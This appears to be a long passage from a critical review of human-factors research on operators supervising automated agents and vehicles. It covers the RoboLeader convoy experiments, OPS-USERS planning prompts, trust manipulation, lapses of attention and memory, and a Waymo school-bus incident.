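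Among participants who received no explanation, those in Experiment 2, who had a fuller map, accepted far fewer wrong proposals than those in Experiment 1. But they also refused more than four times as many right proposals, and their d′ was almost the same, so they were mostly more willing to refuse rather than better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra hazards on the map gave participants more reasons to refuse, and they do not consider the low number of wrong acceptances very informative on its own. Wright's (2016) dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, likewise reports that more information about the surroundings led to more refusals regardless of what RoboLeader explained.

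### Why naming the hazard helped

RoboLeader's reason in Experiment 1 contained almost no new information for participants. The map already showed the hazard, and Wright and colleagues point out that participants had everything they needed to route the convoy without RoboLeader. The reason did not include the fact that the hazard had cleared, so a participant who had never read command's update could not have learned from the reason that the detour was unnecessary.

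Yet wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 to 1.14 when the reason was shown. This suggests that many participants who did not see the reason had read the update but failed at a later step. They may have failed to connect it with RoboLeader's proposal, forgotten it at the moment they needed it, or felt too unsure to overrule the software. Seeing "dense fog" next to the proposal could help with any of these problems.

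Another possibility is that participants who saw reasons from the start read command's updates more carefully because they could compare them with those reasons. In that case, some of the improvement came from better reading.

The procedure also rules out some ways workload could have caused the wrong acceptances. Every participant acknowledged every RoboLeader proposal within the 15 seconds allowed, so nobody missed one. The simulation then paused until the participant accepted or refused the proposal, so nobody had to decide while scanning for threats. If workload caused the wrong acceptances, it must have done so earlier, when command's update arrived or while the participant was trying to remember it.

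(Some wrong acceptances may not have been failures in the participant's eyes. The experimenters had told people in Experiment 1 that the detour was at least as safe as the original road. Someone who knew the fog had lifted could still have thought there was no harm in going round.)

### Why the age of the information made things worse

The experimenters meant the time stamp to make participants think about the quality of RoboLeader's information, but they explained only what it showed, not how to use it. Wright and colleagues conclude that it created ambiguity and that participants who were unsure how to interpret it deferred to RoboLeader. One participant might consider an hour-old report fresh and accept the detour, although command's update was even newer, while another might see a six-hour-old report as a reason for doubt.

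Wright and colleagues also describe these participants as overwhelmed, which fits the results less well. The time stamp added one number to a short message, and overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw the time stamp reported less time pressure (46 vs. 62) and less frustration (34 vs. 49) than those who saw only the reason, although neither difference is significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared.

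The trust ratings fit deference better. They averaged 61.6 when RoboLeader added a time stamp to its reason and 54.4 when it gave the reason alone, a significant difference. The time stamp may have made RoboLeader look better informed than it was. But participants rated their trust after the missions, so those who had accepted most of its proposals may have had fewer occasions to doubt it.

In Command, participants who saw the age did best on questions about objects and people around the convoy, and scores on predicting what would happen next rose with the amount of explanation. Answers about the reasons for their own choices did not differ significantly between the groups. So the participants who saw the age followed the situation at least as well as the others and still accepted 44% of the wrong proposals. Wright and colleagues think these participants had shifted attention from the route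 to the surroundings. That shift might be expected to help them find more threats on the camera feeds, but they found about as many as the other groups.

Scores on the complacency potential questionnaire give the trust account little support. They did not predict refusals in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, people with higher scores accepted more wrong proposals, but they also refused more right ones and trusted RoboLeader less. This looks more like difficulty judging the proposals than excessive trust in them.

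### Do fast answers show complacency?

Wright and colleagues took quick decisions as a sign of complacency. The table gives average decision times, in seconds, for the wrong proposals.

| Explanation | Exp. 1, accepted | Exp. 1, refused | Exp. 2, accepted | Exp. 2, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| Reason | 6.1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| Reason and age | 7.9 | 8.1 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

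In Experiment 1, participants without an explanation made the most wrong acceptances, and on average they took slightly longer over them than over correct refusals. The group with the fewest wrong acceptances made them fastest, in 6.1 seconds on average. Only 11 people contributed to that average, and the difference in time between their wrong acceptances and their correct refusals was not significant.

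Response time ran from when RoboLeader's alert appeared to when the participant chose a route, so it includes finishing any task already under way, reading the proposal and deciding. A participant who finished answering a question from command and then accepted the proposal without thinking would have a longer response time, and would seem to have considered the proposal carefully.

Wright and colleagues treat slow wrong acceptances in Experiment 2 as errors of judgement and the quicker ones in the group that saw the age as a possible sign of complacency. This depends on which of their figures one uses. One table gives that group an average of 12.4 seconds, which is less than the 14.4 seconds of the group that saw only the reason. A later table, which compares the two experiments, gives 15.7 seconds, which is more. (The times for Experiment 1 have a similar problem. One table puts the average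 over all wrong proposals at three to four seconds, about half the average for either acceptances or refusals, while another puts it at seven to eight.)

Eye-tracking could have shown whether participants read command's updates, but Wright and colleagues used it to estimate workload. They averaged pupil size and the number and length of fixations over whole missions. They found no significant differences in Experiment 1, but in Experiment 2 participants who got no explanation had larger pupils, which suggests that they were working harder. These averages don't show whether a participant looked at the command window before accepting a bad detour.

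### Failing to notice

Attentional tunnelling means keeping attention on one task or display for so long that more important things go unnoticed. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, studied it with a single ground robot. While operators were busy with a task, the battery ran low and the automation turned the robot back. The operators continued the task although the robot was already leaving. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and attribute the tunnelling to the conflict between the operator and the automation.

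None of the main explanations fits this result well. An operator who is struggling against the automation has not left the job to it, and one robot is a small fleet. Failing to notice is not the whole explanation either, because the operator can see that the robot is heading the wrong way, and may also have seen the battery warning without realising that it explained the robot's behaviour.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, argue that a conflict with automation absorbs almost all of an operator's attention, and that aircrews may persist in it despite auditory warnings. This counts against the idea that a sound spares the operator from checking a message window. People who are concentrating on something else can fail to hear an audible sound, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. In a study by Dehais and other colleagues, some pilots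 missed an auditory alarm during a demanding landing in a simulated cockpit. Researchers at ISAE-SUPAERO, the French aerospace institute where Dehais worked, have also reported a high rate of inattentional deafness in simulated air traffic control.

The record of an unanswered alarm does not show whether the pilot never heard it or heard it and ignored it. Asking the pilot afterwards helps, but someone who heard the alarm and forgot it a moment later would also say there was no alarm. To distinguish these cases, the ISAE-SUPAERO researchers have tried measuring a brain signal called the P300, which typically appears about a third of a second after a person registers a relevant event. A weak P300 after an unanswered alarm would suggest that the pilot had not registered it, while a normal one would suggest that the failure came later.

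Comparing groups can sometimes show, without brain recordings, whether operators missed an alert or noticed it and did not act. In the drone experiment with four kinds of alert, busy pilots whose alert gave mostly false alarms took much longer to look at the gauges than those whose alert mostly missed failures. Both groups were doing the same inspection task, so the task alone does not explain the difference. The slower pilots probably heard the alert and put off responding, as the discounting account predicts.

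Operators can miss changes on a screen in much the same way. Normally a change attracts attention because it produces a flicker or movement. If it happens while the operator is blinking, looking at another window or watching something else flash, the operator misses the flicker or movement and has to compare the new picture with a memory of the old one. People are surprisingly bad at this, and their failure to notice the change is called change blindness. It can easily happen on a tactical map, where an icon that changes from "threat" to "clear" while the operator is typing a reply looks as if it had always been "clear".

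Experimenters have tested for this in simulated reconnaissance missions with air and ground vehicles, in which participants also had to identify targets, plan routes and answer messages. Only some of the map changes coincided with a visual disturbance, and the procedure was sensitive to the difference. Operators can miss a change this way without trusting the automation or discounting its messages. Workload contributes, because busier operators look away from the map more often, but an operator with time to spare can also look away at the wrong moment.

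### Looking without using

Operators also fail to use information they have looked at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch had participants supervise a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and at some point gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants had to open the relevant readings one by one to check a diagnosis, so the log recorded what each person had looked at.

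Some people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, as the attention account predicts. Others had opened them all and followed the diagnosis anyway. Manzey and his co-authors concluded that some people discount readings that contradict the aid, while others look at the readings without taking them in.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model fits people who look at the readings without taking them in, but it is harder to reconcile with people who discount them. Discounting the readings is also the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, since these people doubted the accurate instruments and believed the faulty aid. An operator would make the same mistake by reading that the fog has lifted but accepting RoboLeader's detour, assuming there must be a good reason for it.

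In test-track experiments, drivers supervised highly reliable car automation for 30 minutes, until the car ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 crashed while looking at the object. They evidently did not realize in time that they had to act. If they expected the car to deal with the object, trust kept them from responding in time even though they were looking at it. A measure of gaze would have classed them as attentive.

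### Noticing and then forgetting

An operator can read a message, understand it, intend to act on it and then forget it. Operators had many chances to forget during the convoy missions. If an update arrived two minutes before the proposal it concerned, about three other messages would have come in between, and some of those required an answer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that memory mattered. Before the missions, participants judged whether sentences made sense while trying to remember letters, a standard test of working memory. In Experiment 2, people who remembered fewer letters accepted more wrong proposals, though their scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation. When Wright and colleagues divided the same participants into a high and a low group, the number of correct refusals did not differ significantly. Participants either accepted or refused every wrong proposal, so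 both analyses used the same data, and their disagreement suggests the link is fragile. Experiment 1 also showed no significant difference between groups. Working memory also helps people combine information from several places, so even a strong link would not have shown that participants forgot the updates.

Operators can forget the main task as easily as the message. The Northwest Airlines crew in 1987 received the air traffic controller's update but forgot the checklist that the update had interrupted. The risk of forgetting may be another reason so many of the missile controllers answered chat first. They no longer had to remember a question once they had answered it, whereas a missile that needed a new target stayed on the screen as a reminder. Cummings did not test this explanation, and if the controllers did reason this way, it delayed their work on the more urgent job.

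Forgetting is the least tested of these failures in the supervision of several vehicles. To isolate it, experimenters would have to confirm that a participant had understood a message, interrupt them for varying lengths of time, and then see whether they acted on it. The length of the interruption alone would be a poor predictor of forgetting, because ten seconds spent answering an unrelated question might cause more of it than a minute spent watching the vehicle that the message was about.

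### Which step fails, and when

Operators are most likely to miss a change when it makes no sound, happens outside their view, or comes while they are attending to a conflict or a difficult manoeuvre. When an audible alert has been unreliable, they more often seem to notice it but delay responding, at least if they have other urgent work. When a message contradicts an automated recommendation and the operator has time to decide, as in the convoy experiments, the operator seems more likely to fail to connect the two or to disbelieve the message. Several of these failures can be explained by either trust or heavy workload, so neither explanation is tied to a particular step.

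The OPS-USERS logs do not show whether operators missed a message or saw it and did not use it, although most operators probably noticed the flashing replan button at least some of the time. The button presses recorded in Skitka's study have the same limitation for wrong directives. The convoy experiments come closer to separating the two, because naming the hazard helped so much in Experiment 1, but they do not show who had read command's updates.

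A small change to the convoy experiments would do much to show whether operators missed the message or saw it and did not use it. The simulation already paused at every proposal. During the pause, the experimenters could hide the message feed and ask the operator whether the fog was still there. They could also check the gaze record to see whether the operator had looked at the update. They could then interpret each wrong acceptance as follows.

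| Looked at the update | Answer about the fog | Probable failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | Still there | Missed the message |
| Yes | Still there | Did not take it in, or forgot it |
| Yes | Lifted | Did not connect it with the proposal, believed RoboLeader instead, or saw no harm in the detour |

Asking some participants the same question just after the update arrived would show whether they never took in the update or later forgot it. The question would also remind participants of the fog, so the experimenters could ask it only after a participant had chosen a route, or ask it at a few proposals and exclude those from the error count.

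## What unheeded information costs the mission

An operator who misses, forgets or disbelieves a message makes the next decision without it. The effect on the mission depends on how often such messages would have changed the decision and how much harm a wrong decision does.

### What a message is worth

Suppose a software agent such as RoboLeader proposes 100 routes, of which 66 are right. With each proposal, command sends a message that always reveals whether the agent is wrong. An operator who accepts every proposal and never uses the messages is right 66% of the time, while one who uses every message is right 100% of the time. An operator who uses half of them, picked at random, catches half of the 34 mistakes and is right 83% of the time. If a is the share of proposals that are right and u is the share of messages the operator uses:

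share of right decisions = a + (1 − a) × u

Only 34 of the messages can change a decision, so it matters which ones the operator uses. Using those 34 would be enough to reach 100%, while using fifty that all confirm good proposals would leave the operator at 66%. Ignoring a message is harmless if reading it would not have changed the operator's decision, but the operator can rarely know this in advance.

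A message that arrives after the convoy has turned off the road can't improve the decision. If a quarter of the messages arrive too late, even an operator who reads them all makes the right decision only about 92% of the time.

| Messages the operator uses | Right decisions, all messages in time | Right decisions, a quarter too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% |
| Half | 83% | 79% |
| All | 100% | 92% |

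Reading also takes time away from other work. Let d be the share of messages that arrive in time, G the time that a wrong route wastes and t the time it takes to read a message. The average gain from reading one is:

gain = (1 − a) × d × G − t

If a wrong route wastes 60 seconds and reading a message takes 10, each message saves an average of 0.34 × 60 − 10 = 10.4 seconds when all arrive on time, and 5.3 seconds when a quarter are late. If the agent is right 90% of the time, reading a message takes four seconds more than it saves, even when every message arrives on time, so the operator would do better to ignore them. Reading becomes worthwhile again if a wrong route could lead the convoy into an ambush, because G is then very large.

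Useful messages can also be hard to find among the others. In each convoy mission, only two of about 60 messages gave a reason to overrule RoboLeader. Eighteen were questions that participants had to read anyway. If each of the rest took five seconds, an operator would spend three and a half minutes reading them to avoid two wrong detours. That makes sense only if avoiding a wrong detour is worth more than about 105 seconds of other work. In the first convoy experiment, participants who saw no explanation made about 77% of their decisions correctly. They would have got 67% right by accepting every suggestion, so they achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

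### Prompts that operators ignored

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examined what happens when operators ignore prompts from planning software. In its OPS-USERS missions, the software prompted operators to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports that the planner could produce plans within seconds, but the experimenters held back the prompts to control operators' workload.

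Frequent prompts increased workload and worsened overall performance. Operators who cooperated with the planner performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who ignored its prompts. At least a third of operators ignored the set intervals, and about 35% were frustrated with the planner, according to surveys after each trial.

The operators who ignored the prompts still saw new plans. They replanned when they chose to, often in quick succession, and pressing the replan button brings up the planner's latest schedule whether or not the button is flashing. They may well have seen more plans than the operators who waited for prompts. They ignored the planner's advice about when to look, so the difference in performance doesn't measure the effect of missing a plan. Cummings and colleagues attribute the harm to ignoring the prompts and replanning rapidly, and the comparison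 does not separate the two.

Replanning without a prompt could also be sensible, because at the 120-second setting a better schedule might have been available for most of two minutes before the button lit up. Operators generally did not wait that long. Leaving a prompt unanswered also does limited damage in this system, because the vehicles keep following the last approved plan and can swap tasks among themselves without the operator's approval.

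The experimenters set the prompting rate, so they had good grounds to conclude that frequent prompts raised workload. But operators chose whether to follow the prompts, so other differences between them may explain their performance. Those with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better, while negative attitudes towards drones were associated with poor performance. Experienced players may have been quicker with a map and a mouse, which would have helped them whether or not they followed the prompts. Struggling operators may also have started replanning rapidly because the mission was going badly.

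In a later experiment, described in Clare's (2013) *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, 31 operators each completed two ten-minute missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and the other with prompts every 45 seconds. Average utilisation was above 70% for almost the whole mission with the faster prompts, but only briefly at the start with the slower ones. The operators replanned more often with the faster prompts, but performance did not differ significantly between the two rates, so considering more plans does not seem to have helped.

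### Giving operators control of the prompts

Because so many operators had ignored the fixed intervals, Clare and colleagues added a dial that let 29 operators choose any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each operator had three 15-minute sessions, one starting with the interval set to 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, but their choices stayed close to the starting value. In sessions that started at 30 seconds and in which the operator never turned the prompts off, the median average interval was still 30 seconds.

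The researchers conclude that the dial let operators regulate their workload, since utilisation no longer differed significantly between the starting intervals. They also think operators were more likely to follow prompts whose timing they had set. The evidence is a modest correlation (.325) between the average prompting interval and how often operators replanned. It is unclear which caused the other, because an operator who wanted to replan often would also have had reason to ask for frequent prompts.

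Performance still differed between the starting intervals:

| Outcome | Difference between starting intervals |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Fewest when prompts started at 30 seconds |
| Time spent tracking targets | Least when prompts started at 30 seconds |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Most when prompts started at 45 seconds |
| Area searched | No significant difference |

Clare and colleagues take these results to confirm that prompting operators too often at the start harms performance. But operators were about equally busy in all three conditions and replanned about equally often on average, so it isn't clear how a 30-second starting interval would have harmed performance. The average interval operators chose also did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. The three sessions used different scenarios, which the researchers considered similar in difficulty. If each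 scenario was always paired with the same starting interval, a difference in difficulty could have produced the whole effect.

### When the planner needs overruling

Following every recommendation from a mediocre planner worsens mission performance. Clare compared operators with an "obedient human" mission, a baseline for what the automation achieves with little guidance. The obedient mission covered 56.2% of the search area. Across 96 missions by real operators, average coverage was 63.0% and the best was 85.0%. Sixteen of those missions covered less than the baseline, so intervening could also reduce coverage.

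In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration*, Cummings and colleagues report that human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but did not significantly improve tasks that required fast, precise calculation. This suggests that operators have more reason to overrule the planner on where to search than on which vehicle should do which task.

Operators who are more satisfied with the planner can perform worse. In an earlier set of 60 missions, high-performing operators intervened more and were significantly less satisfied with the planner's plans than low performers were. The high performers covered about 77% of the area and the low performers 53%. This is only a correlation, and operators who are good at the task may also be better at spotting a poor plan.

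Clare found a similar pattern in a simulated search and rescue experiment, in which teams of two supervised 24 robots. The robots searched a building by themselves, but an operator could take manual control of one at a time. The operators who intervened least found significantly fewer victims. Those who intervened most found no more victims than those who intervened a moderate amount, and reported more time pressure. Participants complained that the robots kept returning to places they had already searched, so at least some had good reason to overrule the software.

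### Changing operators' trust

*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) reports an experiment meant to test the effect of trust more directly by changing it before the mission. Clare's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

After training, 48 students and researchers at MIT were assigned to three groups. One group read six favourable comments from earlier users of the planner, who called it fast and smart, for example. Another read six complaints, and the third read nothing. Each participant then supervised four simulated vehicles in two 20-minute missions and rated their trust in the planner every two minutes.

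Praise raised trust during the missions by about 15% compared with the group that read nothing, but complaints did not lower it significantly. A longer questionnaire at the end showed no significant difference in trust between the groups, so the effect of the comments seems to have worn off as people gained experience with the planner.

Clare had built a computer model of the operator and the planner, which predicted that less trust would lead to more intervention and better searching:

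| Comments read beforehand | Predicted area searched |
|---|---|
| Complaints | 68.6% |
| None | 62.7% |
| Praise | 60.3% |

In the experiment, the area searched did not differ significantly between the groups. This is a weak test of the prediction about complaints, because they did not clearly reduce trust. Praise did increase trust, but the model predicted that this would reduce the area searched by only 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily go undetected with 16 people per group.

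The result was different for frequent video game players, who were more inclined to trust the planner too much. Those who had read complaints performed 10% better than those who had read praise. None of the experiment's five hypotheses concerned gaming, so this result needs a separate test. It also seems to conflict with the 2010 experiment, in which, according to the researchers, players did better because they cooperated more with the planner. Cooperation may have helped in 2010 because it replaced frantic replanning, but hurt in this experiment because it replaced useful guidance.

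The chat results don't support the idea that trust in the planner makes operators neglect messages. Participants who had read complaints took 61% longer than those who had read praise to answer one chat question and 46% longer to answer another. (Clare reports the same test statistic for both comparisons, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.) The groups did not differ significantly on three other secondary tasks. Clare suggests that operators who trusted the planner had more attention to spare. The messages came from the command centre and could not be used to check the planner, so the trust explanation gave little reason to expect slower replies from operators who trusted it.

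The experiment also tested delay by running a graph of the area searched so far 120 seconds behind in one of each participant's two missions. The model predicted that this would reduce the area searched from 66.1% to 63.1%, but there was no significant difference overall. Operators could still see the vehicles and the map without delay, so the late graph may have changed few of their decisions.

### Drone teams that communicate by chat

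McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, studied pairs of people on a simulated air defence task. Team members communicated by chat and also received text messages from an automated decision aid. The researchers varied task load across two levels and the aid's reliability across three.

On every measure of performance, teams did worse under the higher load, but a reliable aid limited the decline. The experimenters controlled both load and reliability, so the effect is probably causal. However, teams with an unreliable aid could have read every message and done worse because the advice was bad, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the messages.

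The researchers also compared teams. A team's average spatial working memory, the ability to keep locations in mind, predicted performance better than the other kinds of working memory they measured. This makes sense because, in this task, a message about an enemy's position is useful only while the reader remembers that position.

Teams did better when they more often told each other where enemies were and exchanged friendly remarks, but worse when they used more words. Long messages take time to write and read, so brevity may have left more time for the task. But a team in trouble also has more to discuss, and a team that finds many enemies has more locations to report. Friendly remarks could also result from doing well. An experimenter could test whether brevity helps by giving only some teams a word limit and comparing the results.

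### Wrong targets and lost vehicles

The speed of replies to messages is easy to measure but may be a poor indicator of mission performance. In Clare's experiment, some participants saw a graph with a reference line showing what high-performing operators had achieved, while others saw a lower line. Late in the mission, those with the high line responded faster to a chat question and to an order to search part of the map, but they did no better on any measure of mission performance and were 30% less confident in how they had done. Clare thinks they may have turned to chat out of frustration with the main task, much as some of the missile controllers had put chat first.

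Attacking the wrong target is a much more serious outcome, and missed chat messages could plausibly lead to it in these missions. Every five minutes, a message gave new rules of engagement, including when operators could destroy hostile targets. Other messages revealed whether unidentified targets were friendly or hostile. An operator who missed either kind of message could destroy a friendly target, or a hostile one without permission.

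Such mistakes occurred in 14 of the 96 missions. Participants who had read complaints about the planner made them in 11 of their 32 missions, compared with 3 of 64 for everyone else. Clare reports a p-value of 0.002, but he seems to have run the test only on the 14 missions with mistakes, and its statistic of 13.0 is the highest possible for 14 missions. The p-value is therefore little help in judging whether the difference was due to chance. Each person completed two missions, so as few as six people could have made the mistakes in those 11. Even then, comparing people instead of missions would give a p-value of about 0.04, which is suggestive in a study that compared many outcomes.

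Clare favors the explanation that these participants had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood the rules, which fits their slow answers to two of the chat questions. They could also have misidentified a target or broken the rules out of frustration. Lower trust is a less convincing explanation, because their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of participants who had read nothing.

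Clare's five measures of mission performance cover the area searched, targets found, time spent tracking, and correct and mistaken attacks, but not lost vehicles. Refuelling was also automatic, so an operator could not lose a vehicle by overlooking a fuel warning. To measure such losses, experimenters would have to let a simulated drone run out of fuel when its operator fails to respond.

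## Whether laboratory findings hold for trained operators and fleets in service

Most participants in these experiments were students new to the system they used. Skitka's volunteers worked with their automated aid for about an hour, and the people in Clare's experiment on praise and complaints supervised their vehicles for 40 minutes in total. Operators in service have been selected and trained, know that a mistake can kill someone, and may use the same console for years.

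These differences could make operators neglect messages less often or more often. Training speeds up routine tasks, which should leave more time for chat messages. But if people check automation less after long periods without a failure, as the student experiments on complacency suggest, short sessions may understate how often operators neglect messages in service. Even the more reliable automation in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment left two malfunctions uncorrected every ten minutes, whereas an operator in service could go months without seeing one.

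Professionals make the same kinds of mistakes as students. Airline pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator made both omission and commission errors, and Navy personnel in another study answered chat messages before redirecting missiles. It is less clear whether the effects are as large in professionals, or whether they depend on the automation in the same way.

### Does more automation make its failures worse?

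In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two others published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when software does more of a given stage of the work or takes over later stages, such as choosing an action instead of just presenting information. With more automation, people did better at routine work and tended to have a lower workload, but when the automation failed, they did worse and had poorer situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

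The harm seemed most likely when a system helped select actions instead of only analysing information. RoboLeader proposes a specific detour, so by this measure it is riskier than a map that only marks hazards.

Even if the effect is real, more automation can still be worth having. If it saves two minutes of work per hour but adds 30 minutes to each failure, it saves time overall as long as failures are more than 15 hours apart. If a failure can destroy a vehicle, failures must be much rarer for the automation to be worthwhile.

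In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) considered the evidence for this trade-off weak where the work is complex. They looked for it among licensed operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, and did not find it.

They had doubted level-of-automation models for some time. Their slides for *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", list simulator experiments going back to 1997. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they ask why design guidance still relies on models whose predictions they consider questionable.

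Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected to the choice of automation, the way the experiment assessed situation awareness, and the lack of any measure of routine performance. The missing measure matters because the lumberjack effect is a trade-off, and testing it requires measuring both sides. They added that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support, and that the experiment may have had too little statistical power to detect it.

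Studies of experts often have low statistical power because experts are scarce and expensive to recruit. For example, if two groups of ten operators differ by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect, a standard test has only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 64 operators per group. A nonsignificant result therefore can't establish that professionals are immune to an effect found in students. To support that claim, experimenters would need to show that their data rule out an effect as large as the one found in students, or use Bayesian statistics to compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect.

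Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion about complex work. They have good reason to doubt that a designer can use a meta-analysis of mostly simpler tasks to predict how a trained control-room crew will respond to a failure. But a single experiment that did not find the effect is weak evidence that it disappears with training. The dispute is also about how people cope when automation fails, so resolving it would not show whether trained operators read their messages.

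### Experienced drone operators and pilots

Porat and colleagues tested experienced operators with several video feeds. In one experiment, ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events, which did not occur at the same time. Seven of the ten gave up before the end.

The researchers then gave operators an easier task, reporting vehicles that entered or left a building, and added tools such as one that automatically moved a camera through a list of points. With three drones, a single operator using these tools missed 3% of the vehicles, while a team of three without them missed 1%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the single operator. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, compared with three and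 a half for the single operator. Adding people can therefore reduce how much is missed, but it can also create more messages to coordinate.

Operators working alone with four drones felt lost, and some watched only three feeds or fewer. Limited capacity is the simplest explanation. Trust in automation doesn't explain this well, because no software was watching the neglected feed for them. Nor does discounting of unreliable information, because the feed was accurate. The evidence is thin, because only five operators took part in this condition and the researchers found it difficult to analyse.

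In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) tested five professional military helicopter pilots with an average of 2,265 flight hours. In a helicopter simulator, each pilot followed text instructions on a side screen to assign tasks to a growing number of drones. Occasionally, the instruction was to look at a particular drone, and eye-tracking cameras recorded how long the pilot's gaze took to move from the side screen to that drone on the map.

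| Drones | Responses measured | Median time | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

The researchers had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven objects. They concluded that the limit was well below this because the median response time rose when pilots went from two drones to three. But that rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), nor was any other difference, and the median with four drones was almost as low as with two. The researchers argue that the rise would have been significant without some very slow responses in the two-drone condition, which they blame on too little training, but setting aside results after seeing them is a weak basis for a conclusion.

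The design could also have hidden a real decline. The drones arrived gradually, so pilots had the most practice by the time they had the most drones. (The number of responses is puzzling too. Five pilots with eight queries each should give 40 responses, but the table has 59.)

Response time may not be a very sensitive measure of awareness either. The researchers' example of poor awareness is a pilot who looked in three wrong places before finding the right drone. The search took half a second, about the same as the median with two drones. The path of the gaze was more informative. Pilots who confused two drones tended to look first at the one they had handled most recently.

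The experiment's main limitation for explaining unheeded messages is that these pilots had just read an instruction to look. It measured whether they knew where a drone was, not whether they would notice an unexpected message about it. Even with seven drones, they took about a second on average, far less than the delays of a minute or more that a queue of tasks can cause.

### A robotaxi asked a question and got the wrong answer

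Robotaxis provide evidence from ordinary service. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires.

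Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

The agent answered the prompt wrongly rather than ignoring it. This is also the reverse of automation bias, because the car had done the right thing and the agent's answer changed its behaviour. Ignoring the prompt might have been safer if the car would have kept waiting.

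The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not determined the probable cause. The agent may have misread the video, hurried, or inferred from other drivers passing the bus that its signals were off. The agent may also have expected the answer to be "No". If, for example, only one in 20 such prompts concerned a bus with active signals, an agent who always answered "No" would be right 95% of the time and could easily get into the habit. That habit would resemble discounting an alarm that is usually false, but nothing in the NTSB's account shows that the agent had it.

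The agent's answer also can't explain Waymo's wider record with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an evaluation in October 2025. In December, about a month before the January incident, Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Austin's school district has counted at least 19 violations, according to *Senate Report*, a trade-press article in School Bus Fleet. *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (Chen, 2026) reported in November on a new federal investigation into whether the recall had worked.

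Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo had already failed twice to fix the problem and had refused the school district's request to stop driving during school bus hours. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Its recommendations will not be binding.

### How busy are remote agents?

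Waymo reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. That is far more than any operator handled in the experiments, but the numbers aren't comparable because a remote agent responds only to vehicles that request help and doesn't monitor all 43. Some of the fleet will also be parked or charging at any given time.

An agent's workload depends heavily on how often the vehicles request help. School Bus Fleet reports that all seven companies questioned by Senator Markey's office refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The table assumes 43 active vehicles per agent and 30 seconds per request.

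| Each vehicle asks for help | Agent's utilisation |
|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes | 72% |
| Every 2 hours | 18% |
| Every 10 hours | 4% |

Agents in the first row would be about as busy as the operators in the more demanding OPS-USERS missions. Agents in the last row would have almost as little required work as Hart's participants, who were distracted 44% of the time. Without the companies' figures, outsiders cannot tell whether overload or boredom is the greater risk.

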